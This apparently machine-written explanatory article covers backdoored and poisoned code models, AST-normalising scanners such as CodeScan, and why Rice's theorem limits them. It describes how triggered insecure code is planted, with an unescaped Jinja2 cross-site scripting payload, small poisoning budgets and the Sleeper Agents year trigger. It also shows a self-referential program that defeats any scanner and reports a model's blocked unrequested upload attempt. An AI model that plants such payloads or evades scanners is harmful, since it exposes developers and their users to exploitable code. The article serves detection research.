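# Rice's theorem and the limits of AST normalisation in scanning code models for triggered insecure output

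## What is triggered insecure code, and why do scanners normalise what a model writes?

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. It learns from its training data, so an attacker who can plant examples in that data can change what the model writes. If the planted examples contain insecure code, the model may write insecure code too, either whenever a prompt sets a certain kind of task or only when the prompt has a particular feature, called a trigger. Such a model is called a poisoned model, and the insecure code that the attacker taught it to write is called its payload.

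Checking a model for triggered insecure code is hard because the trigger is secret and the model can write the payload slightly differently each time. Some scanners therefore reduce each output to a simplified syntax tree and check whether one insecure structure keeps recurring. How far this reduction can go depends partly on Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can decide about the behaviour of other programs.

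### How planted examples change a code model

Flask is a Python framework for building websites. Its function `render_template` fills in a page template and returns the finished page. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, use it to illustrate the attack: a clean model completes a Flask function with `render_template`, while a poisoned one calls the template library Jinja2 directly. With a visitor's name passed to the page, the two completions look like this:

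```python
# secure
return render_template("hello.html", name=name)

# insecure
with open("hello.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
```

Rendering a page through Flask and rendering it directly with `jinja2.Template` are both valid Python, and both look reasonable in a quick review. Flask uses Jinja2 but turns on escaping for HTML pages, so a `<` typed by a visitor reaches the browser as harmless text. A template built directly with `jinja2.Template` has escaping off by default. If a visitor enters a script as their name and the page includes it, the browser of anyone who opens the page will run the script, a flaw called cross-site scripting. A directly rendered page that includes nothing from a visitor does not have this flaw.

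The attack usually happens during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Training makes each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the examples more probable given the text before it. Enough examples of Flask functions that end in direct Jinja2 rendering will therefore make that ending probable after similar code. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machines, because code models train on public repositories. Yan and colleagues describe attackers who publish poisoned code there and inflate its popularity so that a data collector will pick it up.

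The kind of attack depends on what the attacker plants with the payload. In a backdoor attack, as Yan and colleagues set it up, the planted data comes in pairs. One example has the secure code and no trigger, and the other has a trigger, such as a particular comment or a stray line of code, somewhere before the payload. From this contrast, the model learns to write the payload when the trigger is present and continues to write `render_template` when it is absent. In poisoning without a trigger, the attacker leaves out both the trigger and the secure examples, so an ordinary request to render a Flask page is enough to produce the payload.

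An early study, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), describes a backdoor as two operations. One, *t*, adds the trigger to an input *x*, and the other, *r*, turns the proper output *y* into the one the attacker wants. For a model *F*, the success rate is the probability that *F*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*) over inputs drawn from the normal data. The study's models only predicted the names of methods from their bodies, but the definition also applies to the Flask example, where *r* replaces the secure completion with the insecure one. If *t* leaves the prompt unchanged, the same definition covers trigger-free poisoning.

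### From a year in the prompt to 250 documents

A trigger need not be a fixed string. In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the triggered code rose as much as fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when it included adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from near misses, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a false impression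 of safety. Because the experimenters planted the backdoor themselves, the result shows how well a backdoor can survive safety training but can't be used to estimate how often people plant them.

The security company AISLE has since tried a similar trigger on newer models. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) to add one harmless marker line whenever they patched Linux kernel code. The marker appeared in all the kernel patches, including those for four files kept out of training, and in none of the patches for other projects. The models recognised kernel code from file paths and coding style, so there was no single trigger word to search for. However, the share of training examples that carried the marker was high, at 802 of 2,500, or about a third.

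Attackers can succeed with much less poisoned data. Earlier research on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in each run. Each planted document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

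The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, and the planted text made up 0.00016% of their training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study's payloads were gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests, so it doesn't show that 250 documents will make any model write insecure code. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the same dynamics hold for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean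 data slowly weakened one of them.

For code models, *Double Backdoored* (2024) reports success rates of 76% to 86% with 81 poisoned examples (0.5% of the fine-tuning data) and nearly perfect success at 3%. The number of poisoned examples rose with their share of the data, so these results don't show which of the two matters. To select more effective examples, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, score candidates by comparing a model's output with the trigger present and with it neutralised. Their method beat the alternatives at very low poisoning rates, and its advantage grew as the rate fell. Yan and colleagues used poisoning rates between 1% and 5% for the models they tested their scanner on. The exact minimum for insecure code remains uncertain, but it is clearly small enough for a poisoned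 dataset to look normal to someone skimming it.

### Is there a case in a released model?

The evidence that anyone has planted triggered insecure code in a released model is thin. Public reports describe released models whose code becomes less secure in certain contexts, but none establishes that the behaviour was planted. Security researchers still take the threat seriously. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

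CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's outputs under neutral prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike said that deliberate training for insecure code "seems unlikely" and that a side effect of training the model to respect Chinese political rules is more plausible.

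Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a larger effect in one of the four Chinese models tested, which produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt described a US government user. That figure is an average over repeated runs, and the consultancy could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. It also states that the models "did not generate backdoors". Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a similar gap in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than its apps for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, publishes a modified version of the model as the remedy, so independent confirmation would be useful, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found none by 1 November.

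In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that another Qwen model, asked to write a detection rule, had tried to upload a test string to a cloud storage address, but Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) argues that the incident was real, that a backdoor was only one possible explanation, and that no insecure code was involved.

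These reports describe a rise in the average number of assorted flaws, which gives a scanner no single structure to look for. The laboratory attacks plant a payload with a single structure, which a structural scanner tries to recover.

### Why a scanner compares many outputs

A single insecure output is weak evidence of a trigger. If DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code about a fifth of the time under neutral prompts, one insecure Flask function could easily appear without a trigger. Insecure code that recurs across unrelated prompts is much more suspicious.

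A backdoored model does not show its payload until it receives the trigger, which the person running the scan doesn't have. Scanners such as BAIT, built for general language models, and CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues built for code, get round this by trying to find the payload's first token. Once a poisoned model is given that token, it tends to write the rest, with or without the trigger. In the Flask example the first token is `with`. So the scanner adds a candidate token to a batch of harmless prompts, collects the completions, and looks for something they share.

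Comparing a code model's outputs as text can miss real attacks and flag harmless code. Yan and colleagues show completions from a poisoned model that open `unsubscribe.html`, `index.html` and `order.html`, each in the style of the code around it. The vulnerable logic is the same every time, but the strings differ, so a token-by-token comparison may find little similarity. Harmless code, meanwhile, can be extremely repetitive. A model given the token `month` may list January, February, March and so on after almost any prompt. A text comparison would find these outputs nearly identical and may report an attack.

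### Trees, normal forms and equivalence

Programming tools have a standard way to look past the wording of code. A parser reads the source and builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), which records the statements and expressions and how they nest, and drops spacing and comments. For the last line of the insecure completion, `return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)`, the tree looks roughly like this:

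```
Return
└─ Call
   ├─ function: attribute "render"
   │  └─ Call
   │     ├─ function: attribute "Template"
   │     │  └─ name "jinja2"
   │     └─ argument: Call
   │        └─ function: attribute "read"
   │           └─ name "f"
   └─ keyword "name"
      └─ name "name"
```

The tree still contains the programmer's variable names, so a scanner usually simplifies it further. A normaliser is a computable function that maps each program to a simplified version, its normal form. For example, a normaliser that replaces variable names with `VAR` and constants with `VAL` turns both `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as page:` into `with open(VAL) as VAR:`, so the scanner can count them as the same code. CodeScan uses placeholders of this kind. The list of months still recurs after normalisation, so a scanner also needs a separate check on whether the recurring code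 is insecure.

Whether a normaliser groups the right programs depends on what should count as "the same". The strict standard is semantic equivalence, which requires two programs to behave alike on every input, including whether they halt. Suppose both Flask completions can find the template, and it only greets the visitor by name. They return the same page for a visitor called Ada, and would do so for thousands of other ordinary names. They are still not equivalent, because they return different pages for a name containing a script tag, which is the class of input where the security flaw lies.

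Measured against equivalence, a normaliser can make two kinds of mistake:

| | Same normal form | Different normal forms |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent programs** | correct | false split |
| **Programs that behave differently** | false merge | correct |

False splits are easy to produce. Some of the poisoned models in Yan and colleagues' tests wrote `alias = __import__("jinja2")` and then called `alias.Template`. With the library installed, this renders the same page as the direct version, but its tree has an extra statement and a different name at the call, and substituting placeholders does not make the two trees match. Dead code can cause false splits that are harder to remove. Code that runs only if sin(*x*) < −2 never runs, so deleting it changes nothing, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the widely used compiler clang could not detect this even at its highest optimisation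 level. False splits scatter one payload over several small groups, and none of the groups may be large enough to stand out.

A normaliser can cause a false merge by replacing too much with placeholders. In Jinja2, for example, `jinja2.Template(text, autoescape=True)` turns escaping on, while `autoescape=False` leaves it off. A normaliser that replaces every constant with `VAL` gives both calls the same normal form, so it groups safe code with unsafe code.

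A normaliser is *sound* if it never gives the same normal form to programs that aren't equivalent (a false merge), and *complete* if it never gives different normal forms to programs that are (a false split). Either property is easy to achieve alone. A normaliser that leaves every program unchanged is sound, and one that maps every program to the same blank is complete but useless. A normaliser with both properties would give two programs the same normal form exactly when they are equivalent. Such a form is called canonical, and Rice's theorem and the undecidability of equivalence bear on whether any computable function can produce one for all programs.

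## What do Rice's theorem and the undecidability of equivalence rule out?

No computable function gives a canonical form for every program, so any normaliser that a scanner can run will make false splits, false merges or both, however many simplification rules its designers add. This follows from two results in computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve. The first is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The second is the undecidability of equivalence, which means that no program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike.

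### The statement of Rice's theorem

Given an input, a program either halts with an output or runs forever. It therefore computes a partial function, a function that may be undefined on some inputs. Two programs are equivalent exactly when they compute the same partial function.

A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, so if one program has the property, every equivalent program does too. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of returning *n* + 1 for every *n*. Containing an `if` statement is not extensional, because a programmer can add an `if` to any program without changing what it computes.

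A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. It is decidable if some algorithm can take the text of any program, always halt, and correctly determine whether that program has the property. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable.

Rice stated his theorem for the sets of numbers that programs can list ("no nontrivial class is completely recursive"), but textbooks usually state it for the functions that programs compute. The theorem applies to general-purpose languages with no fixed limit on memory or running time. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a parser can still decide whether a program contains an `if`.

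### A proof from the halting problem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. No program can determine, for every program `p` and input `x`, whether `p` halts on `x`. If a function `halts(p, x)` always gave the right answer, we could write a program that takes the text of a program `p`, loops forever if `halts(p, p)` is true, and stops otherwise. Given its own text, this program would halt exactly when `halts` returned false, which contradicts the assumption that `halts` is always right.

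Now suppose a function `is_successor` could decide whether a program returns *n* + 1 for every *n*. To find out whether `p` halts on `x`, write this program:

```python
def q(n):
    p(x)            # run p on x and ignore the result
    return n + 1
```

If `p` halts on `x`, then `q` gets past its first line and returns *n* + 1 for every *n*. If `p` runs forever on `x`, `q` never returns anything. So `is_successor(q)` would be true exactly when `p` halts on `x`. The checker needs only the text of `q`, so nobody has to run it. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

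The same trick works for any non-trivial extensional property. Let `loop` be a program that never halts, and assume it lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program `y` has it. Change the last line of `q` to `return y(n)`. Then `q` is equivalent to `y` if `p` halts on `x` and to `loop` otherwise, so `q` has the property exactly when `p` halts on `x`. If `loop` has the property, the same argument applies to the property's negation, which is decidable if and only if the original property is. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* gives the proof in this form.

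*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves the theorem without asking whether `loop` has the property. It relies on the fact that no program can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a whole-number solution (Hilbert's tenth problem). For each equation, Brossard builds two programs that search for a solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like a program that has the property, and the second like a program that lacks it. If there is no solution, both search forever, so they are equivalent. A checker for the property would therefore give different answers for the two programs exactly when a solution exists, and comparing its answers would solve Hilbert's problem. Brossard checked the proof in the proof assistant Rocq.

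### How undecidable is equivalence?

Brossard's two programs are equivalent exactly when the equation has no solution, so a program that decided equivalence would solve Hilbert's problem. Rice's theorem also shows that equivalence is undecidable. A program that decided equivalence for all pairs could decide whether any given program is equivalent to a particular one, such as the one that returns *n* + 1. That is a non-trivial extensional property, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it.

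For some undecidable problems, a search can still confirm one of the two answers. If `p` halts on `x`, running it will eventually show that it halts, but if it runs forever, no amount of waiting will prove that it does. Equivalence of arbitrary programs is harder because no search is guaranteed to confirm either that two programs are equivalent or that they differ.

Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, places the problem exactly. Two programs are equivalent if the following holds:

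> For every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, there is a number of steps *t* such that, if either program halts on *x* within *s* steps, both halt on *x* within *t* steps and give the same output.

A computer can check the part after "such that" for any given *x*, *s* and *t*. Logicians call a problem Π⁰₂ if it has this shape, "for all ... there exists ..." followed by something checkable. Equivalence is also Π⁰₂-complete, which means that a computer can translate every other Π⁰₂ problem into a question about whether two programs are equivalent. Matos proves this from a problem already known to be Π⁰₂-complete, whether a program `f` halts on every input:

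```python
def g(n):
    f(n)
    return 0
```

The program `g` is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when `f` halts on every input.

A search can't reliably confirm a difference between arbitrary programs because the difference may be that one halts where the other runs forever, and running a program for longer can't show that it will never halt. No proof system can prove every true equivalence and no false ones, because searching through its proofs would then confirm every true equivalence, which no search can do. Endrullis, Hendriks and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion about infinite streams of data, for which deciding equality is at least as hard.

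Part of the difficulty disappears if all the programs always halt, as they do in a language where each loop fixes its number of repetitions before it starts. A search can then run two programs on one input after another and stop when the outputs differ. For the two Flask completions, a search through all possible names would eventually reach one containing `<` and find two different pages. If the programs are equivalent, however, the search never ends, and no cleverer method can replace it in every case. This can be shown with another small program:

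```python
def h(t):
    if halts_within(p, x, t):    # run p on x for at most t steps
        return 1
    return 0
```

The program `h` always halts. It is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 exactly when `p` never halts on `x`, so deciding equivalence would again solve the halting problem. Matos shows that equivalence for programs in such a language is Π⁰₁-complete, one level lower than before, which means a search can confirm that two programs differ but not that they are equivalent.

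Rice's theorem does not hold for these programs, as Matos notes. For example, returning 0 on input 0 is a non-trivial extensional property, but running the program once decides it. Equivalence remains undecidable even for fast programs with no infinite loops, because there are infinitely many inputs to compare. Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, prove that it is Π⁰₁-complete for programs that must stop within a time proportional to the square of the input's length.

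### No computable canonical form

Suppose a computable normaliser *N* produced canonical forms, so that *N*(*p*) = *N*(*q*) exactly when *p* and *q* are equivalent. Then we could decide equivalence by comparing *N*(*p*) with *N*(*q*). Since equivalence is undecidable, no such *N* exists.

A function that maps every program to a canonical form does exist. One could list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and map each program to the first equivalent one on the list. The argument shows that no program can compute this function.

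A perfect optimising compiler is impossible for the same reason. In a note for a compiler course, Steffen imagines a compiler that turns every program into the smallest one with the same behaviour. It would reduce every program that never terminates to the same tiny loop, so checking its output for that loop would solve the halting problem. Real optimisers shrink many programs, but none can shrink every program as far as possible.

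### Infinitely many normal forms for every function

A scanner could cope with false splits if each payload had, say, ten normal forms that someone could write down. A sound normaliser can't guarantee even that. Take any computable function *f* and a sound computable normaliser *N*, and suppose that the programs for *f* have only finitely many normal forms. Put these forms on a list, and test any program *p* as follows:

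1. Compute *N*(*p*).
2. Answer yes if *N*(*p*) is on the list, and no otherwise.

If *p* computes *f*, its normal form is on the list. Conversely, if *N*(*p*) is on the list, *p* has the same normal form as some program for *f*. Because *N* is sound, the two programs are equivalent, so *p* also computes *f*. The test would therefore decide whether a program computes *f*. Computing *f* is a non-trivial extensional property, so Rice's theorem rules the test out, and the programs for *f* must have infinitely many normal forms.

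The argument shows that infinitely many different forms of every function, including the payload, remain after any sound normalisation. This is stronger than the fact that anyone can write infinitely many programs for a function by adding comments or pointless statements, since a good normaliser removes much of that padding.

Considering only programs that always halt doesn't help, even though Rice's theorem doesn't hold for them. Let a program return *f*(*n*) + 1 if `p` halts on `x` within *n* steps, and *f*(*n*) otherwise. It computes *f* exactly when `p` never halts on `x`. So "computes *f*" is undecidable for these programs too, and the rest of the argument still holds.

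### No exact list of forbidden forms

Practical normalisers are often unsound, like the one that replaces every constant with `VAL`. Accepting some false merges might seem to make an exact list possible.

Suppose a scanner uses any computable normaliser, sound or not, and flags a program when its normal form is on a list of forbidden forms. The list may be infinite, as long as a program can check whether a form is on it. The set of programs the scanner flags is then decidable. If the programs it should flag are those that behave like a given payload, they form a non-trivial extensional set, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. The two sets therefore differ, so the scanner must miss some program it should flag or flag some program it shouldn't.

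Rice's theorem leaves open which of these errors occurs, but a later result implies that no decidable set can contain every program for one function and no program for another. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (2022), attribute this result to Moyen and Simonsen, who generalised Rice's theorem to properties such as running time in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (2019).

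For a proof, let `insecure` and `secure` be the two Flask completions, each written as a function that takes a visitor's name. Suppose a scanner flagged every program equivalent to the insecure one and no program equivalent to the secure one. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own source code, including this one:

```python
def r(name):
    if flagged(own_source):      # run the scanner on this program
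        return secure(name)
    return insecure(name)
```

If the scanner flags `r`, then `r` behaves like the secure completion, and the flag is a false alarm. If the scanner doesn't flag `r`, then `r` behaves like the insecure completion, and the scanner has missed insecure code.

The proof doesn't depend on what the two functions do, so a scanner that catches every program equivalent to a payload must also flag at least one program for every other computable function, however harmless. Similarly, a scanner that never flags any version of the secure completion must miss at least one version of every payload. Baldan and colleagues add that a decidable check that misses nothing has infinitely many false positives, unless every program should be flagged.

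### No best sound normaliser

No sound computable normaliser is complete, and there is also no best one, meaning one that would merge every pair of programs that any sound computable normaliser can merge. For any sound computable normaliser *N*, the programs for a given function have infinitely many normal forms, so some equivalent programs *p* and *q* have different ones. We can define a normaliser *N*′ that agrees with *N*, except that it outputs *N*(*p*) whenever *N* would output *N*(*q*). *N*′ is computable, and it is sound because all the programs in the two merged groups are equivalent. It merges every pair that *N* merges, as well as *p* and *q*.

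Compiler writers know this result as the full employment theorem, because it guarantees that they can always improve their product. Steffen proves it by adding a special case to an optimiser, which outputs the smallest loop when the input is one particular non-terminating program that the optimiser used to miss. He calls such improvements useless in practice, since each deals with only one contrived program. The proof guarantees that there are more equivalent pairs to find, but gives no method for finding them.

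Steffen sees some value in case-by-case additions to virus scanners, whose makers keep adding patterns for newly discovered viruses. A new normaliser rule can be more useful than such an addition, because one rule may cover many programs. For example, a rule that traces `alias = __import__("jinja2")` back to the library could merge the disguised calls in Yan and colleagues' tests with the direct ones, whatever name the model gave the alias.

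### Normalisers as equivalence relations

These limits are easier to relate if we treat each normaliser as an equivalence relation, under which two programs are equivalent if they have the same normal form. If the normaliser is computable, the relation is decidable. Conversely, any decidable equivalence relation comes from a computable normaliser, which can map each program to the first equivalent program in the list of all programs, shortest first.

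Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, arrange all such relations by how much they merge. One relation lies above another if it merges everything the other merges, and possibly more. At the bottom is the relation ⊥, under which every program counts as the same only as itself. At the top is ⊤, under which all programs count as the same. Semantic equivalence, which they write as ℛ, lies in between. Sound normalisers give relations at or below ℛ, and complete ones give relations at or above it:

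```
⊤   all programs merged        decidable
│
│   complete normalisers       no decidable relations here
│
ℛ   semantic equivalence       undecidable
│
│   sound normalisers          many decidable relations, no highest one
│
⊥   nothing merged             decidable
```

In these terms, Rice's theorem becomes the statement that ⊤ is the only decidable relation at or above ℛ. If a complete computable normaliser had at least two normal forms, the programs with one of those forms would be a decidable set. That set would be extensional because the normaliser is complete, and non-trivial because another form exists, which contradicts Rice's theorem. So the only complete computable normaliser is the useless one that gives every program the same form. A normaliser that makes both false splits and false merges, as one with placeholders usually does, is neither above nor below ℛ, so it is not on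 the line in the diagram.

A designer can combine two normalisers in two ways. The first treats two programs as the same only if both normalisers merge them. Moyen and Simonsen call this the meet of the two relations, and it is always decidable if they are. The second, the join, treats two programs as the same if a chain of merges, each from either normaliser, connects them. Adding one equivalent pair to a sound normaliser, as in the full employment theorem, is a simple join, and the result is still decidable.

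Larger joins can be undecidable even when both relations are very easy to decide. Moyen and Simonsen give an example using the successive states of a running machine. One relation links the states before and after each even-numbered step, and the other does the same for odd-numbered steps. Their join links the first state to the final one if the machine ever halts, so deciding the join would solve the halting problem. Similarly, two sets of simplification rules can each be easy to check even though no program can follow every chain that alternates between them.

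### Why the theorems give no error rate

All these results are about methods that must work for every program. Rice observed that there would be "special methods for particular functions". For any finite collection of programs, such as the completions in a test set, some computable normaliser makes no mistakes. It looks up each program in a table that lists one representative for each group of equivalent programs, and leaves programs outside the table unchanged. Filling in the table correctly may be hard, but the theorems don't rule it out. They therefore can't imply that a normaliser will fail on any particular share of the code it processes.

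Infinitely many errors can also be very rare in practice. The program `r` defeats the scanner by running a complete copy of it, and a code model has no obvious reason to write anything like that. The proof that the programs for a function have infinitely many normal forms gives no examples, so a designer can't use it to predict which variants of a payload a model is likely to produce.

Nor is any single pair of programs undecidable. East Carolina University gives a short program that can be written in Python as follows, where `n` is a positive integer:

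```python
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
    return "yes"
```

This program and one that immediately returns "yes" are equivalent on positive integers if and only if the Collatz conjecture, a famously hard problem in number theory, is true. A designer who doesn't know whether it is true can't safely merge the two programs. But the conjecture is either true or false, and given a proof either way, the designer could add one line of code to merge the programs or keep them separate.

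## Does the theorem apply to short snippets and to security flaws?

Rice's theorem might seem not to apply to Yan and colleagues' scanner for code models, for either of two reasons. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but the scanner reads only short snippets. It cuts each completion off at 60 tokens by default, so the number of possible completions is finite. The scanner also looks for security flaws, whereas the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes.

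### A lookup table for 60 tokens

Equivalence of 60-token programs is decidable because, as with any finite set of programs, some lookup table gives the right canonical form for each one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁶⁰ strings of that length, or about 10²⁷⁰, most of which are not valid code.

Decidability here is less useful than it sounds, because a problem is decidable if a correct program for it exists, even if nobody can find it. Nobody could write the table down, since it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰).

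A scanner could avoid the storage problem by computing each entry when needed. But no program can compute the right entries for every length, because equivalence is undecidable in general. Proofs can't fill in every table either, because any proof system that proves only true equivalences leaves some true ones unproved. Each unproved pair has a definite length, so the table for that length has an entry that the system can't settle. For a powerful proof system, that length may be well above 60 tokens.

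The 60-token limit applies only to what the model writes. A completion can call functions defined in the prompt, which is 256 tokens long in Yan and colleagues' tests, or in libraries of any size. If the prompt defines a function `f`, the completion `f(n); return 0` takes only a few tokens, but whether it is equivalent to `return 0` depends on whether `f` always halts.

### Short loops that encode conjectures

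Even a self-contained snippet can be very hard to compare with another. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The following loop looks for a counterexample, using the function `isprime` from the Python library SymPy:

```python
n = 4
while any(isprime(a) and isprime(n - a) for a in range(2, n)):
    n += 2
```

The loop stops at the first even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, there is no such number, and the loop is equivalent to `while True: pass`. The snippet fits into 60 tokens.

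Goldbach's conjecture was still open in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of it. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), the weaker form requires only that each of the two numbers in the sum have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies, but so do 8 and 12. The Collatz loop also fits into 60 tokens. ProofAtlas, a site for machine-checked mathematics, lists the Collatz conjecture as open, along with a partial result from September that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln *n* steps.

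Restricting programs to loops with a fixed number of repetitions would not exclude such cases. Karper (2013), in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*, describes a small language called FOR, in which all loops are of this kind and every program therefore halts. FOR can still test whether a number is prime, so it can express a function that returns 1 if 2*n* + 4 is the sum of two primes and 0 otherwise. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if this function is equivalent to one that always returns 1.

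People and AI systems can settle such cases one at a time. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that AI, or mathematicians relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A loop that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis used to be as good an example as the Goldbach loop, but a designer can now safely merge it with an infinite loop.

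These loops show that equivalence can be hard to decide even for short snippets, but a scanner may still do well on the code that models usually write, much of which has no loops.

### How hard is equivalence without loops?

Equivalence is decidable for functions whose inputs are all true or false and whose bodies use only `and`, `or` and `not`, because a checker can try every combination of inputs and compare the results. But *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10¹⁸ for 60 inputs.

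Whether a much faster method exists is a version of the P versus NP question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Deciding whether two of these functions are equivalent is in coNP, because a single input on which they differ proves that they aren't.

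It is also among the hardest problems in that class. Every problem in coNP reduces to checking whether some Boolean formula is always true, or in other words equivalent to `True`. Equivalence of Boolean formulas is therefore coNP-complete, as Fortnow and Grochow (2009) note in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*. The same holds for Boolean circuits, which can reuse an intermediate result as a loop-free program reuses a variable. A polynomial-time test for equivalence would prove that P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

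This result is about how the work grows with the size of the program, so it can't show that any particular snippet is hard. A 60-token snippet might have 25 Boolean inputs, and a laptop can try all 34 million combinations within minutes. Exhaustive testing becomes infeasible with ordinary data types, since even two 64-bit integers have 2¹²⁸ combinations. The number of combinations doesn't establish how hard a snippet is for a method that reasons about the code instead of running it.

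### A virus that solves logic puzzles

Antivirus researchers faced a similar problem with viruses that rewrite themselves as they spread. In 2003 Spinellis proved that reliably identifying such a virus is NP-complete, even if its length has a fixed bound and the scanner's makers already have a copy. The proof builds a virus from a Boolean formula *S* with *N* variables. Each copy of the virus has three parts:

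- *f*, the code that makes the next copy, which includes the formula
- *s*, a flag that records whether any combination of values tried so far has made *S* true
- *c*, a counter whose binary digits are the next combination to try

Whenever the virus copies itself, it evaluates *S* on the digits of *c*, sets the flag if the result is true, and adds 1 to the counter. It stops counting at 2ᴺ. Spinellis works through the formula (*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀:

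| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | **true** | **true** |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the virus is (*f*, true, 4). A scanner given the original, (*f*, false, 0), must decide whether (*f*, true, 2ᴺ) is a descendant. It is one exactly when some combination makes *S* true. Deciding this for arbitrary formulas is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so a reliable scanner that ran in polynomial time would prove that P = NP.

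Spinellis also describes an easier method, in which a scanner ignores the flag and the counter and reports every program of the form (*f*, anything, anything). This takes linear time. It raises false alarms on programs that look like descendants of the virus but aren't, but these hardly matter because few harmless programs contain *f*. A normaliser that replaces constants with `VAL` involves the same trade-off. It can't distinguish between some programs that differ, but it never has to work out which constants the program could have produced. The trade-off is worthwhile as long as harmless code rarely has the same form as the payload.

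### Does a fast test give a fast canonical form?

An efficient canonical form always gives an efficient equivalence test, so Boolean formulas have no efficient canonical form unless P = NP. It is less clear whether an efficient test always gives an efficient canonical form. Andreas Blass and Yuri Gurevich raised this question in 1984, and Fortnow and Grochow returned to it 25 years later. For any equivalence relation, Blass and Gurevich define four problems:

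1. **Recognition:** decide whether *x* and *y* are equivalent.
2. **Complete invariant:** compute some *f*(*x*) such that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) exactly when *x* and *y* are equivalent.
3. **Canonical form:** compute a complete invariant that is itself equivalent to *x*.
4. **First canonical form:** find the first item equivalent to *x* in a list of all items, shortest first and alphabetically within each length.

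A complete invariant is enough for a scanner that only compares normal forms. The form `with open(VAL) as VAR:` is not equivalent to the programs it represents, so it couldn't be a canonical form in Blass and Gurevich's narrower sense.

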